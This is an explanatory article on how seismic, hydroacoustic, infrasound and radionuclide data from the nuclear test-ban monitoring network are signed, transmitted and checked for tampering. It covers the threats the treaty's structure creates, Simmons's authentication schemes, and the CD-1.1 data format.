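# Authentication and secure transmission of nuclear test-ban monitoring data

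## What are CTBT monitoring data, and who might want to falsify them?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, in any environment. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. To check that states keep to the ban, the treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System (IMS), which sends its recordings to a data centre in Vienna. The states that host the sensors also own and run them. Other states can rely on the recordings only if they have good reason to think that nobody has tampered with them.

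The treaty is not in force. It takes effect 180 days after every state on a fixed list has ratified it, according to the official text, CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022). The list has 44 states, according to Coxhead and Jepsen's *Putting the CTBT into practice* (2009). Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, as CTBTO announced in *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but the treaty still cannot take effect until all 44 have ratified. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and China, all on the list, have not. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of having tested already, which both deny. Monitoring data are meant to help settle such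 accusations.

The network runs anyway, in what Coxhead and Jepsen call provisional operation. A Preparatory Commission and its technical staff, the Provisional Technical Secretariat ("the Secretariat"), build it and negotiate agreements with the host states. States currently send data voluntarily and under those agreements. "Shall" in the treaty text describes what states will have to do once the last of the 44 has ratified.

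### What the stations record

The full network consists of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. An overview page, CTBTO's *international monitoring system*, divides the stations among four technologies.

| Technology | Stations | What the sensors pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Shock waves in the ground, mainly from underground explosions |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |
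| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations all produce waveform data, which are series of numbers showing how the ground, water or air moved over time. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, give the minimum standards for a seismic station. Most sensors must take at least 40 readings a second, the clock must be accurate to within ten milliseconds, and the data must reach the data centre in Vienna in under five minutes. Primary stations send data continuously, while auxiliary stations send it only on request.

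Radionuclide data arrive more slowly, and there are fewer of them. A station collects particles or gases from the air and measures their radiation, and the final measurements typically reach Vienna 48 hours after the measurement day ends. Coyne and colleagues note that every nuclear explosion since 1980 has taken place underground, so analysts rely mainly on seismic stations to locate a test and estimate its size. But a mining blast or an earthquake can produce a similar waveform. Radionuclide data can show that an event was nuclear, because certain radionuclides come only from fission and analysts can tell an explosion's products from a power plant's leak. A state that tests in secret might therefore want to hide the tremor, the gas or both.

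Stations also send state-of-health data showing whether the clock agrees with world time, whether someone is running a calibration signal, and whether the equipment vault is open. Analysts locate an event partly by comparing when its signals reach different stations, so a false clock could mislead them as badly as a false recording.

All of this goes to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, which stores and analyses it. Computers produce the first lists of events one, four and six hours behind real time, and analysts then correct them. The IDC also screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear, leaving about a hundred a day for a closer look, according to Coxhead and Jepsen's figures from 2009.

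The IDC does not decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. According to FAS's *Article IV*, a commentary that gives the United States' reading of the treaty, the Secretariat cannot even recommend a conclusion about a state's compliance. The Protocol, the part of the treaty with the technical rules, leaves the final judgement on any event to the member states. Many of them run a national data centre, where their own experts can read the IDC's bulletins or, if they have the staff, reprocess the raw recordings. Coxhead and Jepsen contrast this with nuclear safeguards and the chemical weapons ban, under which an international agency assesses the evidence and reports on compliance. The difference matters greatly for data security, because dozens of governments that distrust one another, and in some cases the Secretariat, must be able to confirm for themselves that a recording is genuine.

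### Under Vienna's authority, in the host's hands

Article IV, paragraph 17 of the treaty puts the monitoring system "under the authority of the Technical Secretariat" but leaves every station "owned and operated" by the state that hosts it or takes responsibility for it. This is the central difficulty, because a government that wanted to test a weapon in secret would control access to the nearest official sensors and employ the technicians who maintain them. States that have not joined the treaty can also host stations, as noted in the FAS commentary.

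A handful of provisions deal with this. The most important is paragraph 4 of Part I of the Protocol, which requires host states to cooperate with the Organization "in accordance with the security and authentication requirements" in the operational manuals. Host states must also let the Secretariat into a station to check its equipment and communication links, and must make changes where the station does not meet the requirements. The paragraph leaves the methods of authentication to the manuals, which the Preparatory Commission drafts. The first conference of member states would adopt the manuals after the treaty enters into force, so the detailed rules are legally still drafts.

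Article IV, paragraph 6 forbids states to interfere with any element of the verification system, but they keep the right to protect sensitive sites and activities unrelated to the treaty. A host state could presumably cite that right to explain why it refused access, although the treaty gives it no right to alter a recording.

Under paragraph 14(a), the Secretariat maintains a global communications infrastructure, so the host does not have to supply the whole route to Vienna. Under paragraph 19(b), the Organization pays to run most stations, including physical security "if appropriate" and the agreed authentication procedures. It pays much less for the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, where the host generally covers day-to-day operation. But under paragraph 20(b) the Organization also pays to authenticate data from those stations, so no host can cite cost as a reason for sending unauthenticated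 data.

Similar rules apply when a state offers one of its own stations outside the network as a "cooperating national facility". The Secretariat must certify the station and arrange for the authentication of its data.

### Who would interfere, and why

In the treaty's first year, engineers complained that they had to design monitoring equipment without being told what threats it should defend against. In *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats*, a 1996 report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Craft observed that the test-ban community had not clearly stated which threats it wanted to address and might not have agreed on security requirements either. Craft proposed four system-level threats to guide the design, named possible threat agents, and compiled the requirements that different groups had suggested. Craft also wrote that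 the system would succeed only if it did its job and the international community had confidence in it. An attacker could therefore target either the system's operation or that confidence.

The parties described next are not Craft's list. They follow from the treaty's structure and from what each party would stand to gain.

A host state that has just tested a weapon has the clearest motive to falsify data and the best access to the station. Its technicians could replay quiet data from last week into the recorder, edit the file before it is sent, or unplug equipment and report a fault. In *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, Crawford and Chadwick describe a signing system for an unnamed international monitoring body that closely resembles the CTBT's. They give the unplugging case as their example, in which someone interferes with a station's operation or network link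 to hide events in one place from the organisation.

The host would gain very little by falsifying data about a large explosion. As Coxhead and Jepsen point out, several stations, usually in different countries, would detect most events of interest. A falsified record from one station would therefore conflict with genuine records from the others. Falsification is more tempting for smaller explosions, because fewer stations can detect them and natural events of the same size are far more common. Negotiators used a one-kiloton explosion (equal to a thousand tons of TNT) as the benchmark for comparing network designs. Below that size, data from a single nearby station may be very important.

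Outsiders have less access but may have equally strong motives. A state planning a test near a neighbour's station does not control that station, so it would have to block the link or insert false data into it. An attacker could also forge data showing a suspicious event on a rival's territory. Once the treaty is in force, member states can use monitoring data to request an on-site inspection, which may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and last up to 130 days. The request needs 30 votes out of 51 on the Executive Council, and a convincing forgery might help to win them. GCN (2021) reported that a Greek team was able to interrupt and even falsify data from networked seismic sensors, but that the test-ban organisation's encrypted connections make alteration in transit very difficult.

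A state can try to discredit true data without touching any equipment. After the network detects its test, it can claim that a hostile neighbour, the station's host or the Secretariat in Vienna fabricated the recordings. If nobody can show where the data came from and that they are unchanged, the denial may be enough to keep the Executive Council from acting. Such a denial undermines confidence, the second of the two things that Craft said the system depends on, which is why evidence that satisfies only the Secretariat is too weak. Crawford and Chadwick describe a related abuse, in which a state presents genuine readings from an industrial or nuclear accident, such as those at Bhopal and Chernobyl, as signs of hostile military activity. Securing the data cannot prevent this, because the data are true and only the interpretation is false, so other states need the raw recordings and the expertise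 to reach their own view.

An insider at the IDC in Vienna could also delete a stored recording, drop an event from a bulletin, or send a station a command that disturbs its measurements. Another Sandia paper of 1996, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, recommends guarding against this by authenticating the commands sent to stations as well as the data that come in, involving two people in producing each event bulletin, and dividing control of the keys among several parties. It also identifies the IDC as a possible single point of failure and suggests that national data centres back up its archive. The treaty entitles member states to equal access to all the data, raw and processed, so a national data centre that keeps its own copy of the recordings can produce its own bulletin and compare it with the IDC's.

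### Hashes, keys and signatures

The main technical defence against several of these parties is the digital signature, which rests on two simpler ideas.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, the hash. The same data always give the same hash, and with a good function any change to the data will almost certainly give a different one. A key pair is two matching numbers: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner gives to everyone. To sign data, the owner computes the hash and transforms it with the private key. Anyone can then reverse the transformation with the public key and check whether the result matches the hash of the data they received.

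A toy example with tiny numbers shows the steps. Say a station records four readings, 3, 9, 4 and 2, where the 9 is the jolt from an explosion. As a crude hash, multiply each reading by its position, add up the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 33:

(1 × 3) + (2 × 9) + (3 × 4) + (4 × 2) = 41, which leaves **8**.

The station's private key is 7. The station raises the hash, 8, to the seventh power and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 8⁷ is 2,097,152, the remainder is 2, which is the signature. The station sends the signature with the four readings. The public key is 3, and the divisor 33 is also public. An analyst in Vienna or at any national data centre raises the signature to the third power and gets 8. The analyst then computes the hash of the readings, also gets 8, and accepts the record.

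Suppose someone changes the 9 to a harmless-looking 4 in transit. The readings now hash to 31, but the signature still gives 8, so the check fails. To pass it, the forger needs a signature that gives 31. The correct signature is 4, because 4³ is 64, which leaves 31 when divided by 33, but computing it directly requires the private key.

With numbers this small, anybody could find the 4 by trial and error. A forger could also get past the crude hash by changing two readings so that the total stays the same. Real systems use keys far too large to guess and hash functions designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second recording with the same hash.

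Anyone who holds the private key can sign altered readings, and the check will pass. The signature therefore does not protect against the host state if its technicians can get at the key. The analyst also has to know that the public key belongs to that station. A certificate, which is a signed statement linking the key to the station, serves this purpose.

### Four different things to protect

Data from the test-ban network can be "secure" in four respects, which are best kept separate because the attackers and defences differ.

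Integrity means that the data have not changed since the station signed them, and origin means that they come from the station named on them. Every state can check both using the digital signature, because the public key is available to all. This greatly weakens any claim that someone forged the data in transit or in the archive, though an accused state can still allege that the host misused the key or fed the sensor a false signal.

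Confidentiality means that unauthorised people cannot read the data. A signature does not provide this, so anyone who intercepts the four readings in the example can read them. Encryption can hide them in transit, but secrecy is a minor concern in this system. The treaty entitles all member states to open access to the data, and a state that wanted to hide a test would gain nothing by keeping its station's recordings from outsiders if its rivals still received them.

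Availability means that the data arrive on time. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues explain that the Preparatory Commission's technical working group set requirements for availability, quality and security, and that the Secretariat checks a station against them before accepting it into the network. Signatures do little to protect availability. A host state that cuts the power on the day of a test has forged nothing, so there is no bad signature to find. Analysts in Vienna see only a gap in the data, and from a distance a deliberate gap can look just like one caused by a broken generator.

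## Why does the system use public-key signatures instead of secret codes?

American engineers faced this question in the early 1970s, more than twenty years before the treaty existed, when Sandia had to authenticate data from seismic stations meant to check Soviet compliance with a proposed test ban. Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician, worked on the problem for nearly two decades. In this problem, each side presumes that the other will cheat. Simmons called the side with the instrument on its soil the host, and the side that relies on its data the monitor.

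The American and Soviet demands seem incompatible. As Simmons recounts in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, the Americans had to be sure that the Soviets could not forge a message that the United States would accept. The Soviets had to be able to read everything that left the monitoring station, because otherwise the United States could have used the link to send home information that the treaty did not allow it to collect.

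The second demand ruled out encryption, which armed forces then used to authenticate messages. In a common American procedure, the sender and receiver each held a sealed packet containing the same random string of symbols. The sender opened one packet, added the string to the message and encrypted both. The receiver decrypted them, opened the other packet and checked that the strings matched. This worked only if outsiders could not decrypt the message, because otherwise they could take the string from a genuine message and attach it to a false one. Simmons thought the seismic stations were probably the first application to need authentication without secrecy.

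### Why a shared secret fails

In 1972, public-key cryptography had not yet appeared in the open literature, so Simmons and his colleagues Stewart and Stokes built a compromise from ordinary secret-key encryption. The instrument sent its readings unencrypted and attached a short code, which it computed from all the readings with a secret key. Cryptographers now call this a message authentication code.

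The four readings from the earlier toy example, 3, 9, 4 and 2, show how it works. Their hash was 8. Say the monitor and its instrument share the secret number 5. The instrument multiplies 8 by 5, keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, and attaches the result, **7**. The monitor repeats the sum, also gets 7, and accepts the record. (A real code uses a strong cipher in place of the multiplication, since here anyone could work out the 5 from a single record.)

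The host can read the four numbers but can't tell what the 7 means, and it might be part of a hidden message. The host needs the secret 5 to check the 7, but it could also use the 5 to falsify the data. For example, it could change the 9 to a harmless 4, which makes the hash 31, then multiply the hash by 5 and attach the correct new code, 23.

The 1972 design dealt with this by having the monitor give the host the key only after the data had arrived. The host then recomputed the code, and a match showed that the monitor had hidden nothing in it. To forge a record in time, the host would have had to work out the key from the readings and their code. The monitor would have faced the same hard problem in hiding a message, because it would have had to find a key that turned the real readings into the code it wanted. Using a fresh key for each short block of data could cut the host's wait to roughly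 the time of a satellite round trip, but the host still had to trust the monitor during each wait.

Better timing could not resolve disputes. Suppose the monitor goes to the United Nations with the record 3, 9, 4, 2 and the code 7. The host replies that the instrument recorded 3, 4, 4, 2 and that the monitor put in the 9 afterwards. An arbiter who receives the key can confirm that 7 is the correct code for the monitor's record, but this does not prove the record is genuine, because the monitor held the key all along and could have computed a correct code for any readings. The arbiter therefore cannot tell whether the monitor is framing an innocent host or a guilty host is denying a genuine record.

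A stronger cipher or a longer key would not stop someone who can check a code from forging one, because checking the code means computing it. As Simmons put it, parties who share a secret "can each do anything the other can do". Armies can accept this because a commander does not expect a subordinate to invent orders and blame them on the commander, but treaty partners have to expect that kind of forgery.

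### A chain of private devices

With public-key methods, the host country no longer had to wait to read the data. In Simmons's next design, the United States would place a signing device in the borehole with the seismometer. Only the United States would know the private key, and the device would erase it if anyone tampered with the package. The Soviet Union, and any third party that needed to check the data, would receive the public key. The device would use the private key to transform the readings together with the station number, date, time and message number. The Soviets could reverse the transformation immediately with the public key. They could even read the data before releasing them, but they could not forge them.

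Public-key signatures alone did not settle disputes, since the United States knew the private key and could sign whatever it wanted. Simmons thought the design good enough for a monitor that meant to act alone, for instance by leaving the treaty or resuming its own tests, but it was inadequate for one that had to convince the United Nations or NATO. To convince others, the system must therefore also prevent the accuser from signing data.

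The Sandia team considered having the host, the monitor and an arbiter each contribute part of a single key, so that none of them knew the whole. The scheme was logically sound, but Simmons reports practical difficulties in trusting the equipment. Presumably someone would have had to build the device that combined the parts, and the others would have had to trust the builder.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* presented Simmons's final scheme in 1988, which uses no shared box. The host, monitor and arbiter each build their own device, load it with a private key that nobody else knows, and give everyone the matching public key. The readings pass through the devices in turn, and each device uses its private key to add a layer to the previous one's output. Anyone can remove the layers with the public keys and read the data, but a forger would need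 every private key. The parties can use different algorithms, so each can choose one that it trusts.

Simmons claimed that no group smaller than all the parties together could forge data undetectably, and that no party acting alone could weaken the others' confidence in the data. For example, a host that had tested a weapon could try to disown the recording by publishing its own private key and saying that anybody might have forged the record. That might work in a one-key system, but here the layers from the monitor and the arbiter would still be intact. If the host and the arbiter conspire, the monitor can still rely on its own layer. If everyone else conspires against the monitor, it will know whether a record is genuine but will be unable to prove it to outsiders. Simmons pointed out that the monitor was always in that position under the previous design.

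The 1988 paper called this "a complete technical solution", but the scheme was designed for a few parties at a few sites, and each party that wanted independent assurance had to put its own device down the borehole.

### What changes with many parties

A test-ban station cannot hold a separate device for each of the 179 ratifying states, so the choice was between a secret-key code and a single public-key signature. The table compares the two, with key counts for all 321 stations.

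| Method | Secret keys in the full network | Attached to each recording | Who can check it | Who can forge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One secret key per station, shared with all states | 321, each known to 179 states | 1 code | Any state with the key | Any state with the key |
| A separate secret key for each station and state | 57,459 | 179 codes | Each state, but only its own code | Whoever controls the station's keys; a state can forge only its own code |
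| Public-key signature | 321, each known only to the station's device | 1 signature | Anyone | Whoever has the private key |

If all 179 governments shared one secret key for a station, a leak from any of them would let someone forge the station's data, and none of them could rely on it. Giving each government its own key would prevent that, but every station would need another key for each new member. With either arrangement, a court or a non-member could not check the data without being given a secret key. With separate keys, a dishonest station could also attach valid codes for some states and invalid codes for others, so they would disagree about whether the same recording was genuine.

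In May 1996, four months before the General Assembly adopted the treaty, Draelos's Sandia report *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication for regimes with many parties. The report considered authenticating data at various points in the network, or not at all, and recommended authenticating it at every critical station.

A second paper by Draelos that August, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, recommended public keys for commands to the stations as well. If Vienna and a station shared a secret, a host technician who extracted it could forge commands from Vienna. A station that checks signatures stores only Vienna's public key, which can't be used to sign commands. Draelos also recommended protecting the sensors against tampering, limiting the network services that station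 computers offer, and briefly storing recent data at the station, which would presumably let the station resend data after a broken link or a disputed transmission.

Draelos noted that the test-ban community had not yet agreed on a trust model, which states who has to trust whom, and for what. In Simmons's chain, each party trusts its own device. With one key per station, the states had to negotiate who would watch the key being made and who would vouch for it. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposed requirements for such a system.

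Secret-key methods are still reasonable where fewer people need convincing or the data are sensitive. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, discusses devices that report to nuclear safeguards inspectors, where an outsider can do harm just by reading the messages. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) combined secret and public keys in equipment for monitoring warheads, so that the host could review the data before the monitor saw them. Mukhortova's conference poster compares shared-key codes with digital signatures for readings taken during test-ban on-site inspections, and mentions a special type of signature for cases where only certain people should be able to check it. The station data are different because they are open to every member state, and any state may need to defend them to the others.

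### Why the Digital Signature Algorithm and not RSA

In the late 1990s the best-known public-key method was RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. The toy signature in the previous section, with private key 7, public key 3 and divisor 33, was an RSA signature.

The same keys can also hide a message. To send the station the secret number 6, a sender raises it to the third power, which gives 216, and divides by 33. The remainder is 18, and this is all an eavesdropper sees. The station raises 18 to the seventh power, divides by 33 again, and gets a remainder of 6. So an organisation that distributes RSA equipment for signing is also distributing equipment that can encrypt.

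Many governments controlled exports of encryption technology at the time. According to Crawford and Chadwick, several states in a monitoring body they do not name did not want the body to be responsible for spreading this technology around the world. These states preferred the American Digital Signature Standard and its Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA). Checking a DSA signature does not recover a message from it. The person checking combines the signature with the hash and the public key, and learns only whether they match. Crawford and Chadwick write that DSA keys can "in principle" only be used to create and check signatures.

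This was a decision about export policy, and Crawford and Chadwick do not suggest that RSA signatures would have protected the recordings less well. It also caused two problems. The organisation had hoped to use threshold cryptography, which divides the power to sign among several parties, but nobody had a practical version for DSA. For data sent as separate messages, the organisation chose the common standards for signed e-mail, but these defined identifiers only for RSA, so the contractors had to adapt their software.

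### What a signature assumes about the device

All of these schemes depend on equipment that the mathematics cannot protect. Simmons wrote that a public-key signature identifies the sender only if the sender "can be unconditionally trusted" to keep the private key secret. The 1988 paper assumed that a data-gathering system already existed and that the only way to cheat was to manipulate the data. Campbell, Craft and Snyder (1997), also at Sandia, similarly assumed that attackers can reach the communication lines but that the sensor, the server and the user are safe. They applied their general model to the test-ban network, among others.

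The use of public-key signatures at a test-ban station depends on several assumptions about the signing device. The device must have generated its private key without tampering, and nobody, including the host, the manufacturer and the installation team, may have kept a copy. It must sign only the data it receives from the sensor. If someone opens the case, the device must erase the key before they can read it.

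*CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a Sandia design for monitoring nuclear items that has some of these properties. The sensor unit signs all data at the source and numbers each message, and its enclosure destroys the private key when it detects tampering. Test-ban stations cannot always sign data at the source. Crawford and Chadwick report that in some underground and underwater installations, it was impractical to put the signing device exactly where the sensor collects the data. Any cable between the two carries unsigned readings, and a signature added at the far end will be valid even if the readings were altered on the way.

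*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) uses "authentication" in another sense common among arms control inspectors, to mean the process by which an inspector gains confidence that the equipment works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. Inspectors still need to do this when the data has a valid signature.

The test-ban network is also weaker than Simmons's chain in one respect. Simmons let the monitor build and load its own device, whereas the host runs a test-ban station. If the host's staff extracted the station's private key, they could publish it and claim that someone else had forged an incriminating record, and the record would carry no other party's signature to counter the claim. The best evidence against the claim would be copies of the recording that other states had received before the key became public, and records of the same event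 from stations in other countries.

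## How is a seismic or sound recording signed and checked?

A seismometer turns the movement of the ground into a changing voltage. A digitiser measures that voltage at fixed intervals, turns each measurement into a whole number called a sample, and takes the time from a GPS receiver. The station divides the recording into blocks and signs each one. At 40 samples a second, a ten-second block of movement in one direction contains 400 samples, which take up 1,600 bytes uncompressed at 4 bytes each.

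Stations that send data continuously use a format called CD-1.1 (for "continuous data") or its predecessor, CD-1.0. Both were in use when Coyne and colleagues described the network in 2012, but all new stations used CD-1.1. Equipment makers have worked from revision 0.2 (December 2001) of the CD-1.1 specification, document IDC 3.4.3. Two of their manuals show how a station carries out each step: the *NmxToCD11 Version 1.12 User Guide* (2005), from the Canadian company Nanometrics, and *CD1.1 Tools for CMG-EAMs and CMG-DCMs with Platinum firmware* (2010), from the British company Güralp Systems.

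### Packing and signing ten seconds

A channel is the stream of samples from one sensor in one direction. A typical station with a single seismometer has three channels, one vertical, one north–south and one east–west. The digitiser packs ten seconds of samples from each channel into a channel subframe, along with the channel's name, the time of the first sample and a set of status bits.

The status bits carry most of the state-of-health data. In the Nanometrics system, the digitiser sets the door bit for the whole ten-second frame if someone opens the vault door during that time, even briefly. Other bits show that someone has opened the box containing the signing equipment, that a calibration is under way, or that the GPS receiver has lost its lock. The subframe also gives the time of the last GPS synchronisation and an estimate of the clock error. By default, Güralp Systems' software sets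 a warning bit when the error reaches 1,000 microseconds, a tenth of what the network allows.

Station staff configure which switch controls which bit, so a careless or dishonest operator could leave the door switch unconnected. This may be one reason the CTBTO has the status bits tested again after it modernises a station.

When a ten-second subframe is complete, the digitiser computes its hash and a hardware token signs the hash. In the Nanometrics digitisers of 2005, the token was a removable card of the kind laptops once used, and the signature was 40 bytes long. Nobody can export the private key from the card. The hash covers the time and the status bits as well as the samples, so nobody can reset the door bit afterwards without detection.

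The token protects the key from theft, but it signs any hash it receives, so anyone who could replace the digitiser's software could obtain valid signatures for invented data.

A key identifier appears next to the signature. According to Güralp Systems, it is generally the serial number of the certificate for the station's public key, and the recipient can use it to find that certificate. The identifier is zero for unsigned data, so an attacker could delete a signature and set the identifier to zero to make it look as if the station had never signed the data. To catch this, the receiving software has to know which stations should be signing and treat a missing signature from any of them as a failure.

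The 40-byte signature adds 2.5 percent to the 1,600 bytes of samples. The channel needs one signature for every ten-second block, or 8,640 a day. The table compares these figures with those for other sensors, using the lowest sampling rates and longest frames in the minimum requirements that Coyne and colleagues list.

| Sensor | Samples a second | Frame length | Bytes of samples | Added by a 40-byte signature | Signatures a day |
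|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-period seismometer | 40 | 10 s | 1,600 | 2.5% | 8,640 |
| Long-period seismometer | 4 | 30 s | 480 | 8.3% | 2,880 |
| Hydrophone | 240 | 10 s | 9,600 | 0.4% | 8,640 |
| Infrasound sensor | 10 | 30 s | 1,200 | 3.3% | 2,880 |

Compression raises these percentages because it shrinks the samples but not the signature. The signature is also just part of the overhead. Nanometrics' equipment sends each signed subframe header in a packet of 153 bytes, nearly a tenth of the 1,600 bytes.

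Longer blocks would need fewer signatures, but they would arrive later, since the digitiser cannot sign a block until it is complete. A single altered bit would also invalidate more of the recording.

### Building the frame

A computer at the station then gathers the subframes for the same ten seconds into a data frame. The frame begins with a header, which includes a sequence number, and ends with a trailer. In CD-1.1 the trailer has room for a second signature covering the entire frame. Nanometrics treats this signature as optional and makes it with a separate token on the central computer.

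At an array, where many sensors are spaced apart, the central computer must limit how long it waits for late subframes. Güralp Systems gives an example with three sensor sites, whose subframes take one, two and three seconds to reach the computer. All three sites finish recording at the same time. The first subframe arrives after one second and starts a three-second timer. The other two arrive before the timer runs out, so the computer sends one frame containing all three.

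If the slowest link fails for five seconds, the frame goes out with only two subframes, and the third follows later in a separate frame. Vienna can therefore receive data for the same ten seconds split across two frames with different sequence numbers, even though nobody has interfered with it.

The trailer also contains a checksum, a number computed from the frame's contents so that the recipient can detect transmission errors. It does not protect against an adversary, because anyone can compute it without the private key that a signature requires. Güralp Systems' *CMG-DM24 User Manual* describes a simple checksum used in the company's own data format, which is the remainder when the sum of all the bytes in a block is divided by 65,536. A forger who lowers one byte by 50 can make the checksum match again by raising another byte by 50 or by writing in the new checksum. The CD-1.1 checksum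 is better at catching accidental errors, but a forger can recompute it too.

### Where the station signs

The Secretariat wanted stations to sign data as close to the sensor as possible. *Seismic Data Acquisition System (SDAS) Component Evaluation*, by Kromer, Harris and Townsend, summarises the Secretariat's 1999 requirements. Stations must sign all data at the sensor sites, and must digitise and sign it inside an enclosure that detects tampering. A dedicated hardware device must compute the signature, generate its own keys and never disclose the private key.

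The alternative is to sign at an array's central facility. This is cheaper and easier to manage because the operator needs one token in a guarded building instead of a dozen spread across the array. But the samples travel to that building unsigned, and some seismic arrays are up to 60 kilometres across. Anyone with access to the cables, radio links or central computer could change the samples before the token signs them.

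When each digitiser signs its own data, the central computer can delay or delete a subframe but cannot alter it undetected. The Nanometrics system relies on this. Its digitiser sends the samples and the signed headers separately, in the company's own format, and the central computer reassembles them into CD-1.1 subframes. If the computer gets a single byte wrong, the signature check fails. Signing at the digitiser does not protect the wire from the sensor or the sensor itself, which someone could feed a false signal.

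Some equipment falls between the two. The American system that Kromer and colleagues tested in 2002 had a borehole digitiser from one manufacturer and a separate signing device from another, both at the sensor site. Samples passed unsigned from the digitiser to the signing device, so their security depended heavily on the alarms around the equipment. The signing device correctly reported when its own case was opened, but the team lacked the hardware to test the alarm on the vault or wellhead. *Evaluation of the Geotech SMART24BH 20Vpp/5Vpp data acquisition system*, by Hart and Rembold, describes later tests of a borehole digitiser with its own signing card, which avoids passing unsigned samples between separate devices.

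Hydrophone recordings are harder to sign at the sensor. Six of the network's eleven hydroacoustic stations use these underwater microphones, which are suspended in the deep ocean, typically three to a cable. Each hydrophone has its own underwater digitiser, and a fibre-optic cable carries the samples ashore. In the network that Crawford and Chadwick describe, engineers could not always put the signing device under water too.

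Maintenance is a more likely obstacle to signing data at the hydrophone than data volume, since a signature adds only 0.4 percent to ten seconds of data. Underwater equipment is required to run for an average of 20 years between failures, and a broken signing token would be hard to replace. If the signing device is on shore instead, the samples cross the sea floor unsigned. Tapping the cable at depth would be difficult, but the host state controls the building where it comes ashore. The other five hydroacoustic stations avoid the problem by using seismometers on steep-sided islands, where sound waves from the ocean turn into ground movement.

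### What the check reveals

The IDC's software in Vienna uses the key identifier to find the station's public key, then uses that key to check each subframe's signature. National data centres can do the same with their own copies. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes both checks.

The station itself does not necessarily check signatures. In Güralp's 2010 system, the software that collects subframes from an array's sensor sites cannot validate signatures and passes the subframes on unchanged. If somebody altered a subframe on its way to the central facility, nobody would notice until it reached Vienna.

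Auxiliary seismic stations reply to the IDC's requests by e-mail. Coyne and colleagues describe three formats for the reply. Two contain only the samples, and the third contains the whole signed subframe, converted to text, so the recipient can still check the signature.

The table shows what happens to a frame with both kinds of signature under several attacks, assuming the attacker has none of the private keys.

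| What the attacker does | Channel signature | Frame signature | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters one sample before the central computer builds the frame | Fails | Passes | Other channels pass |
| Alters one sample on the way to Vienna | Fails | Fails | Other channels pass |
| Sends an old frame again, unchanged | Passes | Passes | The start time is old, and Vienna already has data for it |
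| Sends an old frame with a new start time | Fails | Fails | None needed |
| Removes a frame | None to check | None to check | A missing sequence number and a ten-second gap |

If someone lowers the 217th of the 400 samples from 5,120 to 120 to flatten a peak, the channel signature fails. The failure doesn't show which sample changed or what its original value was, so all ten seconds of that channel become suspect. If the frame signature still passes, the change happened before the central computer signed the frame, and if it fails too, the change probably happened later.

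Noise on the line, faulty memory or an out-of-date certificate can make a signature check fail, so a failure does not prove that anyone tampered with the data. The checksum helps identify the cause, because noise will normally make it fail too, whereas a competent forger would have corrected it. If signatures keep failing but the checksums are correct, the station may have changed its key while Vienna is still using the old certificate.

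The signed subframe contains its start time, so a host cannot replace this week's data with a quiet ten seconds from last week, even though that recording has a valid signature. Crawford and Chadwick say the data in their system also contain replay detection information.

The software has to rely on the start time, not the arrival time, because data often arrive late for innocent reasons. After an outage, for example, a CD-1.1 station sends its newest data first and works backwards through the rest. But the start time is only as accurate as the station's clock. An attacker who fed the digitiser a false GPS signal might get it to sign quiet data with a future time, then hold the data back until they were needed.

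Removing a frame doesn't invalidate the signatures on the others, so CD-1.1 detects missing frames through sequence numbers and "acknack" frames, in which the sender and receiver compare lists of what each has sent and received. The station can then resend a missing frame from its own store. Stations must be able to hold at least seven days of data, either on site or at the national data centre.

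Sequence numbers cannot reveal that a host discarded data before the central computer numbered the frame. In the Nanometrics system, the program that builds the frames also numbers them, so the numbers would be consecutive despite the loss. The time record would still have a gap, which the host could not fill without the private key.

### When a signature fails

According to Sandia National Laboratories, the IDC does not use data that fail the signature check to detect events. This stops a forger from faking an explosion or shifting the apparent location of a real one. Crawford and Chadwick add that the receiving centres alert their operators to failures, and that national data centres may keep their own records of them, which makes it harder for anyone to hide an incident.

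Under this rule, an attacker who cannot forge a recording can still have it excluded by changing one bit in every subframe. For event detection, this is as effective as cutting the cable, but it leaves failed subframes as evidence that something went wrong with the data and not just with the power or the link.

Checking signatures also takes a lot of computing. The smallest new seismic array that meets the requirements has twelve channels, if it uses a single broadband instrument. With ten-second frames, this one station produces 103,680 channel signatures and 8,640 frame signatures a day, a total of 112,320, or about 1.3 every second. Crawford and Chadwick found the load significant enough that their organisation was still working out how much capacity it needed.

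### From 40-byte signatures to elliptic curves

In the late 1990s it was still uncertain whether ordinary monitoring stations could do all this. Many seismic stations already existed when negotiators chose them for the network, so engineers had to add signing to old equipment as well as build it into new designs. *Data surety demonstrations* (1998), by Draelos and three other Sandia engineers, reported successful trials of both and of the key management they required. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* reported that by August 1999 engineers had shown that authentication worked for continuous seismic and infrasound data.

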